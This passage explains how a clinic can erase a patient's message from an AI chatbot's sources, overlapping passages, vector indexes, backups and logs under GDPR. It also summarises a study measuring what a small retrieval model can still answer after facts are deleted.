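Some organisations also treated closing an account as erasure while keeping the customer's data in their internal systems. An AI system has more places where this mistake can happen. For example, a user may see an empty chat history while the index still holds the messages.

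### One message and its copies

By September, Marta's message of 3 March exists in many places at the clinic and its suppliers.

| Copy | What the clinic has to do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Source file with the day's messages | Remove her message | An older version stays in the version history |
| Passages | Delete every passage that contains it | The text also appears in a neighbouring passage |
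| Embeddings | Delete the matching rows | The numbers stay in the index file on disk |
| Summaries and assistant notes | Find and rewrite them | They don't contain her name |
| Cached searches and answers | Clear them | A cached answer repeats the message after its source has gone |
| Backups | Delete her message, or wait until they expire | Someone restores one |
| Exported copies | Tell the recipients | Nobody kept a list of them |
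| Logs | Remove or mask the text | The log's integrity check fails |

Staff should remove the person's data from the source file first, then delete the passages and embeddings, and then clear the caches. If they delete the passages first and leave the source file as it is, the next indexing run will create them again. Ideally, they would stop the indexing software while they do this.

Passages need particular care because they usually overlap. With the default settings of OpenAI's file search tool, almost every word of a long file appears in two passages. Deleting only the passage returned by a search for "Marta" would leave most or all of her message in the passage before or after it. It is safer to delete all of the file's passages and index the corrected version.

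Finding the derived text is harder. A weekly summary might include the sentence "One patient stopped antidepressants because of dizziness", which could identify someone in a village practice but may not in a large clinic. An assistant's note might refer to "the patient from Tuesday's call". A search for Marta's name would find neither. The clinic needs a record of which messages the software used to write each text. A user needs the same kind of record to clean up an assistant's memory.

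The AEPD says that because an agent's memory holds personal data, people must be able to exercise all their rights over it, including access, correction and erasure. It asks that agents be designed to allow this, and recommends memory that administrators can search by content and delete from, with separate compartments for different tasks, cases and users. If the clinic kept each patient's notes in a separate compartment, it could delete Marta's without reading anyone else's. A single shared memory is simpler to build, but then somebody has to decide whom each note concerns.

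### Why a deleted vector can stay on disk

Many vector databases organise their embeddings in a structure called hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW). Each embedding is a point linked to some of its neighbours. A search starts at one point, moves to whichever linked point is closest to the question, and repeats this until it can't get any closer. This finds good matches after checking only a small share of the points.

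Those links make deletion awkward. Suppose point B is the embedding of Marta's message, and a search can reach point C only through B. If the software removes B, no search will find C, which may represent somebody else's message. The software could give B's neighbours new links or rebuild the whole structure, but both take time.

The usual solution is a soft delete, in which the software marks B as deleted and lets searches pass through it but never returns it. According to *Your Embeddings Are PII* (2026), a post on the software engineer's blog tianpan.co, the embedding stays in the index file until a clean-up called compaction rebuilds the file, which may happen rarely or never. Ordinary search programs can work in the same way. In the thread *Removing items from k-NN index*, a member of the OpenSearch forum explained that the program marks a deleted document but leaves it in the index,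 where it still takes up disk space.

Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, gives an example of a database setting that rebuilds a section of the index once a fifth of its entries are deleted. Suppose that the clinic's 50,000 passages fill one such section and that it deletes 40 a month. The rebuild would start after

0.2 × 50,000 / 40 = 250 months

which is almost 21 years, unless something else triggered it sooner. A busy store that changes all the time would get there in days. The delay is therefore longest in quiet stores that rarely delete anything, such as an archive of patients' messages.

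Someone with access only to the search function can't retrieve the deleted embedding, but someone who can read the server's files or obtains an old disk may be able to. Kelly reports that Chakraborttii and colleagues tested this in June 2026 and could still reconstruct soft-deleted embeddings from HNSW databases. Other researchers have built models that turn an embedding back into an approximation of its text, so an embedding is not anonymous even if the clinic's staff can't interpret it.

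Hosted databases can further delay erasure. Pinecone, for example, stores data in files that it never modifies. Each change creates a new file, and the old one remains until a clean-up program confirms that nothing refers to it. The clinic can't see or speed up this process, so it should ask the host for a maximum delay and write it into the contract.

Whether a soft delete satisfies Article 17 is an open question, and most authorities have not issued definitive guidance, according to an earlier post on tianpan.co (2026). The clinic could argue that nobody can find the message through the chatbot any more and that the regulation forbids only "undue" delay. But the clinic still has the data, and a mark beside a record resembles the masking that the authorities did not accept as deletion. The clinic can avoid the argument by rebuilding the index within a month of each request, which is a small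 job for 50,000 passages.

### Backups

Half the authorities in the EDPB's survey raised concerns about backups. Organisations keep backups to recover from accidents or attacks, and a backup that staff routinely edit is less trustworthy for that purpose. The EDPB accepts that changing a backup may not always be advisable. In that case, the organisation should keep track of erasure requests and reapply them to any system it restores.

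Suppose the clinic deletes Marta's message on 1 September and keeps each nightly backup for 90 days. The last backup containing the message dates from 31 August and expires on 29 November, about two months after the deadline for answering her request. The EDPB has not settled whether such a wait counts as undue delay, but it has suggested issuing guidance on this point. One authority found it hard to reach a conclusion on organisations that delete old data in stages over long periods.

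If the clinic's server fails on 10 September and staff restore the 31 August backup, the deleted message returns and becomes searchable again once the software rebuilds the index. To prevent this, staff need a list of every deletion since 31 August, stored somewhere other than the failed server. The list can be just record numbers, without names or text.

Some organisations overwrite the person's data in their backups with random characters, which keeps the file structure intact. The EDPB considers this good practice. Any embedding of that data in the same backup remains unless the organisation overwrites it too.

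### What a small model could still answer after deletion

Even if the clinic removed every copy of the message, the chatbot might work out the fact from other entries. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, measured how often this happens in a publicly available model with 382 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Its developers trained it on Wikipedia text to look facts up in a database instead of memorising them. The database is a knowledge graph of 54.6 million facts, such as "Geri Halliwell, famous for, Spice Girls".

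They deleted each test fact together with every entry that expressed the same fact under other names, and checked that no equivalent entry remained. They then compared the model's answers in three conditions:

1. The database was complete.
2. The fact was gone, but the model could still search the database.
3. The fact was gone and the search was off, so that the model had only its weights.

Right answers in the third condition must come from the weights. Any further right answers in the second come from the search.

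Besides the original database, Raeesi and Roed built twelve small ones about countries, politicians and sport, in four designs and with roughly 100 to 240 facts each. They asked about each fact in six ways, for example as a direct question or as a sentence to complete.

| Database | What it contains | Right before deletion | Right after deletion, search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.6 million facts | About 46% | 0.7% |
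| Base | Each fact once | About 33% | 3.7% |
| Alias | Facts only under alternative names | About 33% | 6.2% |
| Collision | Extra facts about the same subject with different answers | About 46% | 7.2% |
| Noise | Extra facts that lead to the same answer | About 33% | 13.6% |

With the search off, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11% of 12,228 tests (about 13), so its weights had kept almost nothing. The answers that survived came from entries that the deletion had left in the database.

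One test removed the entry "United States, capital, Washington, D.C.", but the database still contained "Government of United States, seat of government, Washington, D.C." The search returned that entry as the closest match, and the model answered correctly. The deletion procedure had missed it because its subject and relation both differ from those of the deleted entry, even though any reader could infer one fact from the other.

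The percentages understate the problem because the model was often wrong even before deletion. In the Noise design, which was intended as the worst case, it answered about a third of the questions correctly before deletion and about a seventh afterwards, so it kept roughly two-fifths of its correct answers. With the original database, it lost nearly all of them.

Deletion can also produce a false answer. In the Collision design, without the entry for the US capital, the model retrieved "United States, largest city, New York City" and named New York as the capital. If the missing fact were about a person, erasing it could lead the system to make a false statement about her, and she would have grounds for a second request under Article 16.

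The software returned the closest entry even when none was similar enough to the question, which probably contributed to both kinds of result. Raeesi and Roed kept this setting throughout, so the experiment can't show how much would have survived if the system had replied that it found nothing. An operator who has just deleted someone's data would be wise to have the system give that reply instead.

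Raeesi and Roed conclude that in this kind of system the database administrator, more than the model, determines what the system forgets. Someone has to decide which related entries to delete along with the original. They propose having the software also delete every entry whose embedding lies within a certain distance of the original's. Alternatively, whoever adds a fact could store its other names as pointers to a single record, so that one deletion removes them all.

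The first proposal works better for facts about countries than for messages from patients. The entries most similar to Marta's message are likely to be other patients' messages about antidepressants and dizziness, which she has no right to erase. The nurse's remark that "she has come off her tablets" might be much less similar. For personal data, the clinic would do better to link each entry to the person it concerns when saving it, and use those links to find what to delete.

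The experiment covers one small model, one search method and short English facts, and a program scored the answers by exact match. The twelve test databases are thousands of times smaller than the original. Most importantly, the model's developers had trained it not to memorise. Ordinary chatbots memorise extensively, so the 0.11% figure may not apply to them. The result about the database is more likely to apply to other systems, because any system that searches by similarity can find a similar entry when the exact one is gone.

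### Erasing data and keeping a log

Alice's company could trace a wrong sales figure because its log stored every passage the search gave to the model. A similar log at the clinic would store a copy of Marta's message each time the search retrieved it. If the search had retrieved it for one question from each of 12 other patients, deleting the message from the store would leave 12 copies in the log.

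The AEPD regards logs as a second memory of an AI agent, containing personal data about its users and the people they ask about. Logs protect people by showing who looked at their data, but storing that data in one more place also puts them at risk. A language model used for several tasks can accumulate the content of all of them, and if the model is an outside service, that content accumulates at another company.

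The clinic might be entitled to keep its log. If the chatbot were a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, the clinic would have to keep the logs for at least six months once those rules apply, and the exception to erasure for legal obligations would cover them. But that exception covers only what the law requires, and the Act doesn't expressly require logs to include the text of retrieved passages. The clinic could also keep an entry that it needs for a lawsuit. It would have to assess that entry individually, which some organisations in the EDPB's survey had failed to do, and restrict who can read it in the meantime.

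For the remaining entries, the clinic has to make the log useful without the text. It has several ways of doing this.

A log entry can record the time, the account, the kind of action and the passage number, but none of the text. The AEPD recommends this for components that serve several tasks, with the content going into a separate log for each task that has its own expiry date. After deleting passage 4821, the clinic could still prove that it contributed to an answer on 12 June, but not what it contained, which would matter if the answer had harmed somebody. The entry also still shows that a record existed and when people used it.

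**Keyed fingerprints.** Instead of the text, the log can store its hash fingerprint. An ordinary fingerprint is weak protection for short or predictable text. Only about 36,500 dates of birth fall within a century, so a program can calculate the fingerprint of each one in well under a second and see which matches. The clinic can prevent this by mixing a secret random key, different for each record, into the calculation:

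tag = H(key, text)

The hash chain that protects the log then covers the tag, not the text. In the toy letter sum used for the federal datasets, "dizzy" comes to 90. Adding a key of 37 gives 127, so the tag is 27. If the previous fingerprint in the chain was 50, the next is 50 + 27 = 77.

When Marta asks for erasure, the clinic deletes the word and the key. The log still contains 50, 27 and 77, and anyone can check that the first two add up to the third, so the chain stays intact. The tag no longer reveals the word, because "fine" comes to 34 and would also have produced 27 with a key of 93. Until the clinic destroys the key, it can test any guess against the tag, so the tag should count as personal data. Once the key is destroyed, nobody, including Marta, can prove what the entry referred to.

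**Destroying an encryption key.** The clinic can encrypt each patient's messages with a separate key and store the keys elsewhere. To erase Marta's messages, it destroys her key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including those in backups, logs and exports. Of the three methods, only this one works on copies the clinic has forgotten.

Deleting the encryption keys fails if a backup of them survives, and it would fail later if somebody broke the encryption. It also doesn't erase text that the software has already decrypted. The search normally needs readable embeddings, so the clinic has to delete these separately, along with the sentence that the nurse copied into an e-mail.

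| Method | What the clinic can still prove | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Full text in the log | Exactly what the model read | Marta's message, once for each time the search retrieved it |
| No content | Which record contributed to an answer, and when | Times, accounts and record numbers |
| Keyed fingerprint, key destroyed | That nobody has altered the log | The same, plus a meaningless tag |
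| Encrypted text, key destroyed | That an entry existed | The same, plus unreadable text |

The clinic could combine these methods by encrypting the full text for the first 90 days, when it is most likely to need it for tracing an error, and keeping only the entry and its tag after that. Whether the remaining data count as erased depends on whether anybody could still connect them with Marta. Times and record numbers might be enough to identify her if she was the only patient who used the chatbot that day. In February 2026 the EDPB was still working on anonymisation guidelines, which should help controllers judge such cases.

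The clinic also has to be able to show that it did what Marta asked. The EDPB lists software that automatically produces proof of deletion among its examples of good practice. The proof can identify records by number, but the clinic will also want to keep her request and its reply in case she complains to the authority. Those letters contain her name, the date and probably the subject she wanted the clinic to forget, so they need their own expiry date and a folder that the chatbot doesn't index.
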